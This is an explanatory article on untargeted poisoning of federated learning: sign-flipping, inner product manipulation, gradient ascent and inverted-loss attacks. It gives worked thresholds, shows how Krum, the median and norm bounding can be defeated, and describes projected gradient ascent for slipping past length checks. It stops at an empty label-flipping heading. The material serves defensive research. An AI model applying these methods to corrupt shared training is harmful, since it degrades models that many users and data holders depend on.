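# Untargeted poisoning attacks in federated learning: gradient ascent, sign-flipping and label-flipping, and how their damage is measured

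## How federated training works and where an attacker can interfere

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each client, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines these changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since photos and typed text are useful training data but are often too private or too bulky to collect in one place. Google has used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank WeBank for credit-risk prediction.

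Federated training protects data by keeping it from the server, which cannot inspect a client's examples or observe its training. The server receives only a list of numbers from each client and has little to check them against. In a poisoning attack, someone who controls a few clients exploits this by sending harmful numbers, which the server mixes into the shared model.

### One training round

Training consists of many rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps: the server selects clients, sends them the current global model, waits while they train, combines what they return, and changes the global model accordingly. Write θ for the global model's parameters. Client k starts from θ, trains on its own data and ends with parameters θₖ. Its update is the difference:

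uₖ = θₖ − θ

The server then applies its aggregation rule to the updates. The default is the plain mean, usually weighted so that a client with more training examples counts for more. If client k holds nₖ examples, the new global model is

θ_new = θ + η · (Σ nₖuₖ) / (Σ nₖ)

where the sums run over the clients selected in that round and η, the server's learning rate, sets how far the model moves. With η = 1 the new global model is just the weighted average of the clients' own models. The weights give an attacker a small opening of their own, because the server cannot verify how many examples a client really has.

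### Local training, loss and accuracy

An honest client trains the model to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. In classification, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Fₖ(θ) denotes the average loss on client k's examples. Its gradient, ∇Fₖ(θ), points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the client adjusts the parameters θ in the opposite direction.

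McMahan and colleagues described two versions of this. In FedSGD, the client computes one gradient per round, and with a step size α its update is uₖ = −α∇Fₖ(θ). In FedAvg, the client takes many such steps on small batches of data before it reports, and uₖ is their sum. A client with 600 examples, batches of ten and five passes over its data takes 300 steps per round. The extra local work greatly reduces communication. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, a small neural network needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy but only 20 rounds of FedAvg with those settings. The extra steps also let corrupted training do more damage, since errors can accumulate over all 300 steps before the server receives anything.

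(Some papers have clients send gradients instead of updates. A gradient points uphill, so the server subtracts it, whereas it adds an update. Anyone comparing attack formulas across papers has to watch that sign.)

Researchers evaluate the global model on test examples that no client trained on. Test accuracy is the share of those examples that the model labels correctly, and *CoSIFL* (2025) defines the aim of an untargeted attack as minimizing it. Test loss is the average loss on the same examples. An attack can affect the two measures differently. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy, and a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 2.3. A badly poisoned model can have the same 10% accuracy but a loss many times higher, because it assigns high probability to wrong labels.

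### Who the clients are

In the simplest experiments, every client holds a random sample of the same data. The data is then independent and identically distributed (IID) across clients, and honest updates point in roughly the same direction. Real clients' data differs because people photograph different things, have different handwriting, and use their phones in different amounts, some far more than others. McMahan and colleagues simulated an extreme case by sorting MNIST by digit, cutting it into 200 pieces and giving each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. The FedAvg settings above needed 229 rounds on this uneven split, compared with 20 on the IID split.

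Some datasets are unevenly divided from the start. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, groups its images by writer, and the writers contribute very different amounts (reviewed in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026). CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has no natural owners, so experimenters must choose how to divide it. The division matters for poisoning because uneven data makes honest clients' updates differ from one another, which makes a harmful update harder to detect.

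Deployments can also be divided into cross-silo and cross-device training. Cross-silo training joins a small number of organisations, typically between 2 and 100, and nearly all of them take part in every round. Cross-device training uses phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, with 50 to 5,000 selected per round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone may take part only once.

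Let β be the fraction of all clients that are malicious. In cross-silo training with full participation, this fraction is the same in every round. When the server draws clients at random, the fraction in a single round can differ widely from β. The number of malicious clients drawn follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*). If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 per round, about a third of rounds contain no malicious clients and about 6% contain three or more.

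### What an attacker can aim for, and how

An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's performance on all inputs, while a targeted attack tries to make the model wrong only on chosen inputs, such as a few particular images. A backdoor attack ties the error to some feature of the input. For example, the model may still recognise cars in general but label every green one a bird, or it may misread any image that carries a small pattern known to the attacker. Papers use these terms differently. Sun and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) counts backdoors as one kind of targeted attack. Some attacks fall between targeted and untargeted, such as one that ruins the model for everyone except a small group of clients.

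An untargeted attack can use either data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data but leaves the training procedure intact. Label-flipping is an example, since the client trains honestly on wrong labels. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or the update itself. Gradient ascent changes the procedure by training to raise the loss, while sign-flipping reverses the honest update before sending it.

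Model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning for each client the attacker controls. Corrupted data has an effect only through the update it produces. A model poisoner can send that update directly, and can also send updates that no training data would produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no training data can make that gradient −50, but a model poisoner can write −50 in its place. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains the difference in strength in the same general way: a model poisoner's update need not correspond to any ordinary training. However, a model poisoner has to break into the software on the device, whereas a data poisoner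 only needs to influence what the device trains on and can plausibly reach more clients. Data poisoning may therefore do more damage in a real system, even though it is weaker per client.

Clients can also fail without an attacker. A process may stall, a connection may garble a message, or a bug in an app may invert every pixel before training. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, for whatever reason. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates, and can work together. A guarantee that holds against such clients also covers deliberate untargeted attacks, provided that its other assumptions hold. Within one round, the server may be unable to tell an accidental fault from an untargeted attack, but an accidental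 fault is not especially likely to push the model in the most harmful direction or to recur in the next round.

### How the server combines the updates

Suppose the model has a single parameter and the server averages updates from ten equally weighted clients. Nine of them send +0.1. If the tenth sends −0.9, the mean is zero and the model does not change. If it sends −9.9, the mean is −0.9, which is nine times the size of an honest update and in the opposite direction. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that when the server uses any fixed weighted sum of the updates, one client that knows the other updates and can send numbers of any size can make the sum equal any value it chooses.

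Robust aggregation rules are meant to prevent this. The table below shows what each common rule would give in the example with −9.9. It also shows the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for each rule on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, uneven data and no attack.

| Aggregation rule | How the server combines the updates | Result in the example | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
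| Plain mean | Averages all updates | −0.9 | 86.6% |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter separately | +0.1 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest | +0.1 | 86.6% |
| Krum | Keeps only the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | +0.1 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages several updates that lie close to their neighbours | +0.1 | 86.2% |
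| Norm bounding | Shrinks every update above a length limit down to that limit, then averages | +0.07 (limit 0.2) | 86.6% |

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the median and trimmed mean for this setting. Both treat each parameter separately, whereas Krum compares whole updates. If the server receives n updates and assumes that f are malicious, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, and keeps the one with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the m lowest-scoring updates, so Krum is the case m = 1. Norm bounding does not require an estimate of f. The server picks a limit M and divides each update u by max(1, ‖u‖/M), where ‖u‖ is the update's length. This limits the length of each update to M but leaves its direction unchanged.

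Robustness can reduce accuracy, as Krum's 46.9% shows. The server keeps only one client's update per round, and when data is uneven across clients, that update reflects only that client's examples. Multi-Krum avoids most of that loss, and practitioners preferred it for years before Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, first proved that it was robust.

They also restate a limit that applies to every aggregation rule. If f of the n clients are malicious, the squared distance between the server's result and the true mean of the honest updates is, in the worst case, at least f/(n − 2f) times the variance of those updates. With 50 clients, this factor is 0.125 if 5 are malicious and 2 if 20 are. The harm a clever attacker can do therefore depends on how much the honest clients differ, as well as on how many clients the attacker controls.

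Most of these rules also require the server to access each update separately, which many systems are designed to prevent. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that protects clients' privacy, the server can recover only the sum of the updates, which makes a median or a Krum score hard to compute.

### Why a small loss can go unnoticed

Researchers disagree about how easy untargeted attacks are to detect. Sun and colleagues focus on backdoors instead because they consider an attack that lowers overall performance easier to detect. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such an attack can go unnoticed for a long time. Their example is a model that would reach 85% accuracy on FEMNIST but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. That drop affects nearly every user slightly, and a competitor might pay to cause it.

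Both positions are right about some attacks. If an attack reduces the model to guessing, the provider will notice at once. A loss of a few percentage points of accuracy is noticeable only by comparison with a model trained without the attack, which the provider does not have. If accuracy were 80%, the provider would probably assume that was the best the task allows. In an experiment, the researcher can train a second model without the malicious clients and compare the two accuracies.

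## Sign-flipping: sending the honest update in reverse

In a sign-flipping attack, a malicious client trains on its own data just as an honest client would and obtains an honest update u. It then multiplies every number in u by the same negative constant and sends the result:

−λu, where λ > 0

The attack takes one extra multiplication and requires no information about the other clients or the aggregation rule. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) defines it with λ = 1, which reverses the update's direction and keeps its length. A λ above 1 also lengthens the update. *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) and *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) both use λ = 4. The formula also works for clients that send gradients, since a reversed gradient also makes the server step in the wrong direction.

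### What reversed updates do to the mean

Suppose the clients' data is so similar that every client would honestly send the same update u, and the server takes the plain mean. Let β be the attacker share among the clients selected in that round. (If the server weights clients by their number of examples, β is the malicious clients' share of the total weight.) The honest clients contribute (1 − β)u and the malicious ones −βλu, so the server gets

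(1 − β)u − βλu = [1 − β(1 + λ)]u

The factor is 1 + λ rather than λ because each malicious client withholds the honest update it would have sent and also adds λ times that update in reverse. The bracket gives the combined step as a fraction of the honest step, and it reaches zero when λ = (1 − β)/β.

| Attacker share β | Step with λ = 1 | Step with λ = 4 | Step with λ = 9 | λ that stops training |
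|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 50% | 0% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0% | −100% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 20% | −100% | −300% | 1.5 |

When a fifth of the clients are malicious, λ = 1 leaves 60% of the honest step, λ = 4 stops training, and any larger value moves the model backwards. When a tenth are malicious, stopping training takes λ = 9. A single malicious client among n needs λ = n − 1, which amounts to sending the negative of the sum of the other clients' updates. Li and colleagues use this message as an example of how one client can cancel a whole round, and Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that one client can force a weighted sum to any value.

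Li and colleagues also ran the attack with λ = 4 on MNIST, using a linear classifier and 20 clients, of which 4 were malicious in one test and 8 in another. Training with the plain mean failed in both tests, as the formula predicts. The bracket is 0 in the first test and −1 in the second, where the model moves up the loss gradient at the rate it would normally move down.

Even at the stopping point, the model keeps moving randomly. Each client in that experiment estimated its gradient from 32 images at a time, so its message contained random error as well as the shared direction. These errors are independent, so they don't cancel as the shared direction does, and flipping with λ = 4 makes the malicious clients' errors four times as large. With 4 of 20 clients malicious, the random error in the mean has four times its usual variance.

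Random selection of clients has a similar effect. In the earlier example of 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, with 10 drawn per round, a round with k malicious clients moves the model by 1 − k honest steps if λ = 9. The average movement is zero, but about a third of rounds move the model a full honest step forward and about a quarter move it backwards.

Unscaled flipping (λ = 1) is much milder. The bracket becomes 1 − 2β, which stays positive as long as the malicious clients are a minority, so they slow training but do not reverse it. At β = 0.2, the model needs roughly 1.7 times as many rounds to make the same progress. The model also converges less precisely, because the useful part of each step shrinks while the random error stays the same size. Unscaled flipping can therefore still lower accuracy in a run of fixed length. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020)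 tested it and reports a significant drop in test accuracy when the server excludes none of the malicious clients.

### Two attacks that papers confuse

A malicious client can reverse its own update or an estimate of the honest clients' updates. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced the second attack, called inner product manipulation. Every malicious client sends −εh, where h is the mean of the honest updates and ε > 0 plays the role of λ. The name refers to the inner product of two vectors, which is negative when they point more than 90 degrees apart. If the server's step has a negative inner product with the direction that lowers the loss fastest, the step raises the loss, provided it is small enough.

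Sign-flipping requires less knowledge than inner product manipulation. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, classes sign-flipping among the attacks that use only the malicious client's own results, whereas inner product manipulation requires the attacker to see or estimate honest updates. Some papers treat the two as the same attack. *FedSECA* (2024) describes an attack in which a client scales its own gradient by 10, and calls it equivalent to inner product manipulation when the gradient's direction is also flipped. The two are equivalent only when all clients would send the same update.

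The notation also varies. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) tests both attacks separately but writes the second as (1 − ζ)h, so its ζ equals 1 + ε, and at ζ = 1 the attacker sends zeros. Zhang and colleagues use the sum of the honest updates in the formula instead of their mean. Taken literally, this makes the same ε 14 times as strong when there are 14 honest clients.

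The difference matters when data is uneven. Let m be the mean of the updates that the malicious clients computed before reversing them. Without an attack, the server would get (1 − β)h + βm. The two attacks give

own update reversed: (1 − β)h − βλm

honest mean reversed: [1 − β(1 + ε)]h

The simple formula, measured against the honest clients' mean, therefore holds for inner product manipulation however much the clients disagree. It does not hold for sign-flipping, because m may point partly or wholly away from h. In a two-parameter model with h = (1, 0), m = (0.5, 0.8) and β = 0.2, inner product manipulation with ε = 4 stops the model completely. Sign-flipping with λ = 4 gives (0.4, −0.64), so the model still makes 40% of the honest clients' progress and also drifts sideways. Stopping the movement along h would take λ = 8. In general, if m's component along h is only a fraction c of h's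 length, the threshold rises from (1 − β)/β to (1 − β)/(βc).

The sideways drift also does damage. If a malicious client holds only images of 3s and 7s, its reversed update mostly pushes the model away from recognising 3s and 7s, and few honest clients may have the data to push back. The attacked run also loses the malicious clients' data, which the clean run trains on. In another MNIST test by Li and colleagues, only two of the 20 clients held each digit. The malicious clients copied an honest client's message without reversing it, but with 4 of them the best possible accuracy was still only around 80%, because two digits had disappeared from training. With 8 malicious clients, it was around 60%.

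When data is IID and the attacker controls many clients, m is close to h and the two attacks are nearly the same. The attacker can then estimate the honest mean from its own clients, without seeing the other clients' updates.

### Why the attack weakens near convergence

A reversed update is only as strong as the honest update behind it. As training converges, the gradient approaches zero, honest updates shrink, and −λu shrinks in proportion. Suppose the model has one parameter θ, its loss is θ²/2, and an honest client moves θ by −0.1θ. At θ = 10 a malicious client with λ = 4 sends +4, but at θ = 0.1 it sends only +0.04. An attacker who begins late in training therefore starts with little force. (Gradient ascent is less limited in this way, because its local steps can grow as the loss rises.)

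That weakness lasts only while the combined step still points forward. If λ is above the stopping point, each round moves the model further from its optimum, where the honest gradients and their reversals are larger. With a bracket of −1 in the same example, θ grows by 10% per round, so an initial error of 0.01 reaches 1 in about 48 rounds.

Uneven data also limits how much sign-flipping weakens as the honest clients' mean update approaches zero. When that mean is zero, inner product manipulation sends a zero update. A sign-flipping client reverses its own update, which is generally still nonzero because it fits the model to that client's own examples, so the reversal still moves the model.

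As the model improves and its gradient shrinks, an attacker can more easily reverse the result of a robust aggregation rule, although the backward steps may be small. Xie and colleagues point out that the guarantees for these rules mostly limit the distance between the server's result and the true gradient. When the gradient is long, a result within that distance still points roughly the right way, but when it is short, the same error can reverse the result's direction. They proved this for the median when malicious clients are just short of a majority. With 12 of 25 clients malicious, the attacker can reverse the median's expected direction once every component of the gradient is below about 0.29 of the honest gradients' standard deviation.

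### Why a large λ is conspicuous

The server can measure the length of each update. If honest updates have similar lengths, one with λ = 9 is nine times as long as the rest. An attacker who controls fewer clients needs even longer updates to stop the plain mean, 99 times the normal length with 1% of the clients. Norm bounding limits the length of each update. If the limit equals the honest length, it cuts any larger λ down to 1, and a minority can then only slow training when honest updates agree.

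With λ = 1, the flipped update has the same length as the honest one, so the server has to check its direction. Gupta and colleagues compare the angle between each client's update and the median update, using an average over recent rounds because a single round is too noisy. In the experiments in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a defence called Zeno, which tests each gradient on a small sample of data, failed completely because a sample of ten examples was too noisy to show whether a gradient's sign was flipped. The paper's own defence accumulates evidence over time and caught every malicious client within 150 steps.

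The effect of λ also shows in two experiments with the geometric median, a robust rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Li and colleagues found that it kept working against λ = 4, where the plain mean failed. In the 2020 experiments, which used λ = 1, neither it nor Krum did any better than the plain mean. The models and settings differed, so λ may not explain the whole contrast. Still, Zhang and colleagues' claim that rules such as Krum and the median effectively mitigate sign-flipping is better supported for scaled-up updates than for unscaled ones.

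Inner product manipulation can exploit Krum's rule of selecting an update with close neighbours. In a one-parameter example from Xie and colleagues, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients all send −0.1. The malicious values are identical and lie near the two smallest honest ones, so Krum selects −0.1 although the honest mean is about 0.22.

On CIFAR-10, with 11 of 25 clients malicious, Krum failed at small values of ε, including ε = 1, but withstood the attack when ε was large enough. By the formula above, the plain mean would keep 52% of its honest step at ε = 0.1. But when Krum selects a malicious update, the whole step goes backwards, although slowly.

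The median has a different weakness. It doesn't depend on how extreme a value is, but it does depend on which side the value lies. In a second example from Xie and colleagues, honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean of +0.1. In their CIFAR-10 test with 12 of 25 clients malicious, the median failed for positive ε, and training got stuck even at ε = 0, where the malicious clients send zeros.

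### Where the attack came from

Both attacks grew out of research on Byzantine failures in distributed training, where the participants were often machines in one data centre. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) tested an "omniscient" attacker that estimated the true gradient and sent its opposite, scaled to a large length. The attack defeated averaging but not Krum. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), attackers sent the negative sum of all correct gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. Using such a large factor tests whether a rule can discard an absurd value, but reveals little about subtler attacks.

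Later in 2018, Li and colleagues used the name sign-flipping for the version in which a client reverses its own message and scales it by a far smaller factor, 4. A few months after that, *Fall of Empires* again reversed the honest mean and showed that Krum had survived the 2017 attack partly because the attacker's vectors were so long.

Current experiments still use large factors. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* applies inner product manipulation with ε = 10 and 9 of 25 clients malicious. With these settings, plain averaging moves the model backwards by almost three times the average honest update in every round.

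## Gradient ascent: training the local model to do worse

An honest client computes the gradient of its loss and steps in the opposite direction, so the loss falls. In a gradient ascent attack, a malicious client steps along the gradient instead, and the loss on its own data rises. Each local step is

θ ← θ + α∇Fₖ(θ)

where α is the client's step size. After the last step, the client sends its update as usual. The attacker only has to change one sign in the training code. Like sign-flipping, the attack needs nothing beyond the client's own data and the global model, and it takes about as much computation as honest training.

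When a client takes a single local step, gradient ascent is the same attack as sign-flipping with λ = 1. The honest update would be −α∇Fₖ(θ), and reversing it gives +α∇Fₖ(θ), which is one ascent step on the same batch. The two attacks are therefore identical in FedSGD, where clients compute one gradient per round.

From the second step on, the attacks differ. A sign-flipping client trains honestly and reverses the total at the end, so it computes each gradient at a slightly better model than the last. An ascent client computes each gradient at a slightly worse model, where the loss is often steeper. For small steps, the gap between the two updates after K local steps is roughly

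α²K(K − 1)Hg

Here g is the first gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Doubling the number of local steps makes the gap between the attacks about four times as large. If the loss had no curvature, H would be zero and the attacks would stay identical.

### A worked example

Suppose the model has one parameter w, whose best value is w*, and the loss is L = ½(w − w*)². The gradient is then w − w*, the model's error. Let the error start at 1, with α = 0.1 and ten local steps.

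Each honest step multiplies the error by 0.9, and ten of them reduce it to 0.349. Each ascent step multiplies it by 1.1, and ten of them raise it to 2.594. The three possible updates are

honest: −0.651

sign-flipped (λ = 1): +0.651

gradient ascent: +1.594

The ascent update is 2.45 times as long as the honest one, so an attacker could get the same result here by sign-flipping with λ = 2.45. Under the plain mean, training stops converging when the malicious updates cancel the honest ones. This happens at β = 0.5 for unscaled sign-flipping and at β = 0.29 for ascent, the solution of 0.651(1 − β) = 1.594β.

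Between those two shares, the error shrinks under sign-flipping but grows under gradient ascent. At β = 0.4, the error under sign-flipping falls by 13% per round, reaching 6% of its starting value after 20 rounds. Under ascent it grows by 25% per round, reaching about 80 times its starting value over the same period.

The number of local steps matters a great deal. The table shows the calculation repeated with every client, honest or malicious, taking the same number of steps.

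| Local steps | Honest update | Ascent update | Attacker share at which ascent stops training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | +0.100 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.410 | +0.611 | 0.40 |
| 10 | −0.651 | +1.594 | 0.29 |
| 20 | −0.878 | +5.73 | 0.13 |
| 50 | −0.995 | +116 | 0.008 |

An honest client slows down as it approaches w*, so its update never exceeds the initial error of 1, but an ascent client's update keeps growing with each step. With a smaller step size of 0.01 and the 300 local steps of McMahan and colleagues' example, the threshold share of malicious clients is about 0.05. A malicious client can also take more steps than the server instructs. If honest clients take 10 steps and malicious clients take 20, a malicious share of 0.10 is enough.

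Extra steps also help an attacker who begins late in training. At an error of 0.01, ten ascent steps produce an update of only 0.016, so ascent starts weakly near the optimum, just as sign-flipping does. But 50 steps would raise the client's error to 1.17 within one round. A sign-flipping client would need a larger λ instead, because its honest update cannot exceed the remaining error of 0.01 and training longer adds almost nothing.

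### What the example leaves out

These thresholds assume that all clients share the same optimum and have no random error in their gradients. They also assume equally weighted clients, a server learning rate of 1 and the same fraction of attackers in every round.

If the malicious clients' data has a different optimum from the honest clients', ascent can do damage well below the threshold. Suppose the honest clients' optimum is 0, the malicious clients' is 0.5, and β = 0.2. Training then converges to 0.1 without an attack, to −0.17 under unscaled sign-flipping, and to −0.79 under ten-step ascent, which leaves the model much further from the honest clients' optimum.

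As the ascent update grows, so does its random error, which comes from computing each gradient on a small batch. Later steps of ascent enlarge the error made in an earlier step, whereas later steps of honest training shrink it. If every gradient has the same error variance, an ascent update after ten steps has about six times the random variance of an honest one. The noise also helps ascent get started when the true gradient is close to zero.

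A real network has many parameters, and its loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The example has a curvature of 1. In a direction with a curvature of 0.1, ten ascent steps give +0.105 and honest training gives −0.096, so the threshold rises to 0.48. An attacker with a share of 0.4 would therefore make the model diverge in the sharply curved direction while it still converged in the flatter one. The 0.29 threshold illustrates how repeated steps compound, but it does not predict the share at which a neural network fails.

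### Why ascent updates can become very long

Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, because the probability p that the model gives to the correct label can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loss is about 23 at p = 10⁻¹⁰ and keeps rising as p shrinks. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so once the model gets every example wrong, further ascent can still raise the loss and lengthen the update but cannot lower accuracy.

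The strength of each step also depends on p. In a two-class model, the gradient with respect to the model's score for the correct label has size 1 − p. It is 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the right answer, and 0.99 when the model gives that answer only a 1% chance. Ascent thus begins slowly on examples the model has learned well and reaches nearly full strength once the model is badly wrong. Honest training has the reverse pattern, with a pull that fades as the model improves. (Honest training on wrong labels fades in the same way, because its loss has a minimum too.)

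How fast the update grows depends on the model. In a linear classifier, the gradient is this bounded force multiplied by the input, so each step lengthens the update by at most a fixed amount. In a deep network, the update can grow far faster because the gradient for one layer's weights contains the other layers' weights as factors. Larger weights therefore produce larger gradients, which make the weights larger still.

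A toy network shows how quickly gradient ascent can make weights grow. It has three layers of one weight each, an input of 1 and a step size of 0.1. All three weights start at size 1, with signs that make the prediction wrong. If the derivative of the loss with respect to the output stays at size 1, each ascent step changes the weights' size from s to s + 0.1s². After ten steps, s is about 6. After 15 it is above 16,000, and at the 19th step it exceeds the largest value that a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold. A server can easily reject an update that contains infinities, so an attacker has a reason to stop earlier even if the server combines updates with a plain mean.

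If the server takes a plain mean, an attacker can also scale up the ascent update instead of taking extra steps. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest multiplying the update by a factor such as 10²⁰. They treat all the model poisoning attacks they consider as equivalent against the plain mean, since each lets the attacker send an arbitrarily long update in a harmful direction. Comparing ascent with sign-flipping is therefore informative only if the attacker leaves the updates unscaled or the server limits their length.

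### Limiting the length, and projected gradient ascent

Norm bounding removes much, but not all, of ascent's advantage. In the worked example, suppose the server sets a fixed limit of 0.651, the length of the first honest update. In the first round, the server shortens the ascent update from 1.594 to 0.651, the same value as sign-flipping. Honest and sign-flipped updates then shrink as the error shrinks, but an ascent client can still send an update of length 0.651.

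With the norm limit and β = 0.4, the model converges to its optimum under sign-flipping, but under ascent the error settles at 0.67, where the honest and malicious updates cancel out. Without the limit, the error under ascent would have grown indefinitely. If the server lowered the limit each round to match the honest updates, ascent would do no more damage than sign-flipping in this one-parameter model, and the threshold would return to 0.5.

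Shejwalkar and colleagues designed projected gradient ascent for servers that check updates. The malicious client first runs gradient ascent on honest data to raise the loss, as before. It then measures the average length of the honest updates available to the attacker, which can come from the malicious clients' own data. If the harmful update is longer than this average, the client shortens it to match, a step called projection. Finally, the attacker adjusts the length to suit the server's aggregation rule. Against norm bounding, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the limit and makes the update as long as the limit allows.

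A gradient ascent update can point in a different direction from a sign-flipped update when the model has many parameters, because ascent follows the loss uphill through several steps, and each step gives more weight to sharply curved directions. With only one parameter, an ascent update scaled to the length of an honest update is the same as a sign-flipped one. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that gradient ascent fits the attack to the dataset and the current global model, which makes it stronger than earlier attacks that start from the average honest update. The size of this advantage depends on the attacker's share of clients and the aggregation rule. Sun and colleagues had already proposed a similar method for targeted attacks, but it worked only against norm bounding.

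An update of ordinary length can still look unusual. If honest clients all send −0.651, a malicious +0.651 has the same length but lies 1.302 away from them. A rule that compares distances, such as Krum, can detect this difference, but a length limit cannot. *DISBELIEVE* (2023) therefore uses gradient ascent to maximise the classification loss, then limits how far the result lies from the mean update. This makes the update harder to distinguish from honest ones, but also reduces the harm each malicious client can do.

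### Other attacks with similar names

Some papers use "gradient ascent" for the effect on the server rather than for what the client does. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024), a gradient ascent attacker sends whatever gradient makes the combined result point opposite to the mean honest gradient. The global model then climbs the loss, even if the attacker never took an ascent step. A client can also run ascent locally while the global model keeps improving, as happens in the worked example when β is below 0.29.

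"Inverse gradient" and "inverted gradient" usually refer to sign-flipping or a variant of it. The inverse gradient attack in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) is ordinary sign-flipping. In the version used in *Federated Behavioural Planes* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), the attacker cannot see the honest gradient, so it reverses the global model's most recent change instead.

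That version of the attack weakens as training converges. In the paper's test on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, its defence mistakenly gave the attacker more weight late in training, because the reversed change had become negligible and the attacker's model closely resembled the previous global model. The mistake mattered less by then because the change was so small.

### The inverted-loss attack

An attacker can also produce ascent by changing the loss function instead of the optimiser. If the client minimises −Fₖ by gradient descent, the update is identical to gradient ascent on Fₖ. Minimising the reciprocal, 1/Fₖ, also raises the loss, but it divides each ascent step by the square of the loss, which scales the steps down more as the model gets worse.

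Prajjwal Gupta and colleagues (not the Gupta group that defined sign-flipping above) published an attack of this family in 2023 as *A Novel Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning Based on Inverted Loss Function*. According to *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), the attacker first inverts the loss to obtain gradients that lead away from the optimum, then uses those gradients to choose wrong labels for a client's dataset. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) lists the same attack under data poisoning and describes it as a change to the training objective that has the effect of label-flipping.

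The name "data poisoning" fits the second stage if the client then trains honestly with the chosen labels, because only its data is corrupt. A client that trains on the inverted loss and sends the result has changed its training procedure. *Federated and Transfer Learning* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences, classes manipulation of the training objective as model poisoning for this reason. Fenoglio and colleagues also call their implementation data poisoning, but they say it aims to create an update that maximises the loss, which is much closer to gradient ascent.

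Even the two-stage version requires more access than ordinary data poisoning. The attacker has to compute gradients from a model, but someone who can only change the examples stored on a phone may never see the model being trained. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker with access to the current model would have little reason to poison data, since they could do more harm by altering the update directly. An attacker without that access could train a substitute model, but the labels would then be only as good as the substitute.

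An experiment by Fenoglio and colleagues shows how closely inverted-loss training can resemble sign-flipping. They plotted the errors of each client's model over time on a synthetic dataset with two input features, and the inverted-loss client moved in the opposite direction to the honest clients. Clients in these experiments normally took just two local steps per round, each on all their training data, with a step size of 0.01. With so few small steps, the gap formula predicts little difference between ascent and a reversed honest update, although the clients' use of momentum complicates the comparison. In a separate test on diabetes data, a label-flipping client drifted away from the honest clients but did not move directly opposite to them. Because the two tests used different datasets, the attack may not be the only cause of the difference.

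Other researchers have asked how much of a gradient attack's damage an attacker can reproduce by manipulating only the training data. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* starts from a harmful gradient and looks for training examples that would produce a similar one. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, allow the attacker to change labels but not the examples' features. They report the first evidence that label changes alone can support an availability attack, which is meant to make the whole model unusable. Their attacker chooses labels based on the harm they will do to the model, while the standard label-flipping attack uses a fixed rule and needs no gradients.

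## Label-flipping: honest training on wrong labels

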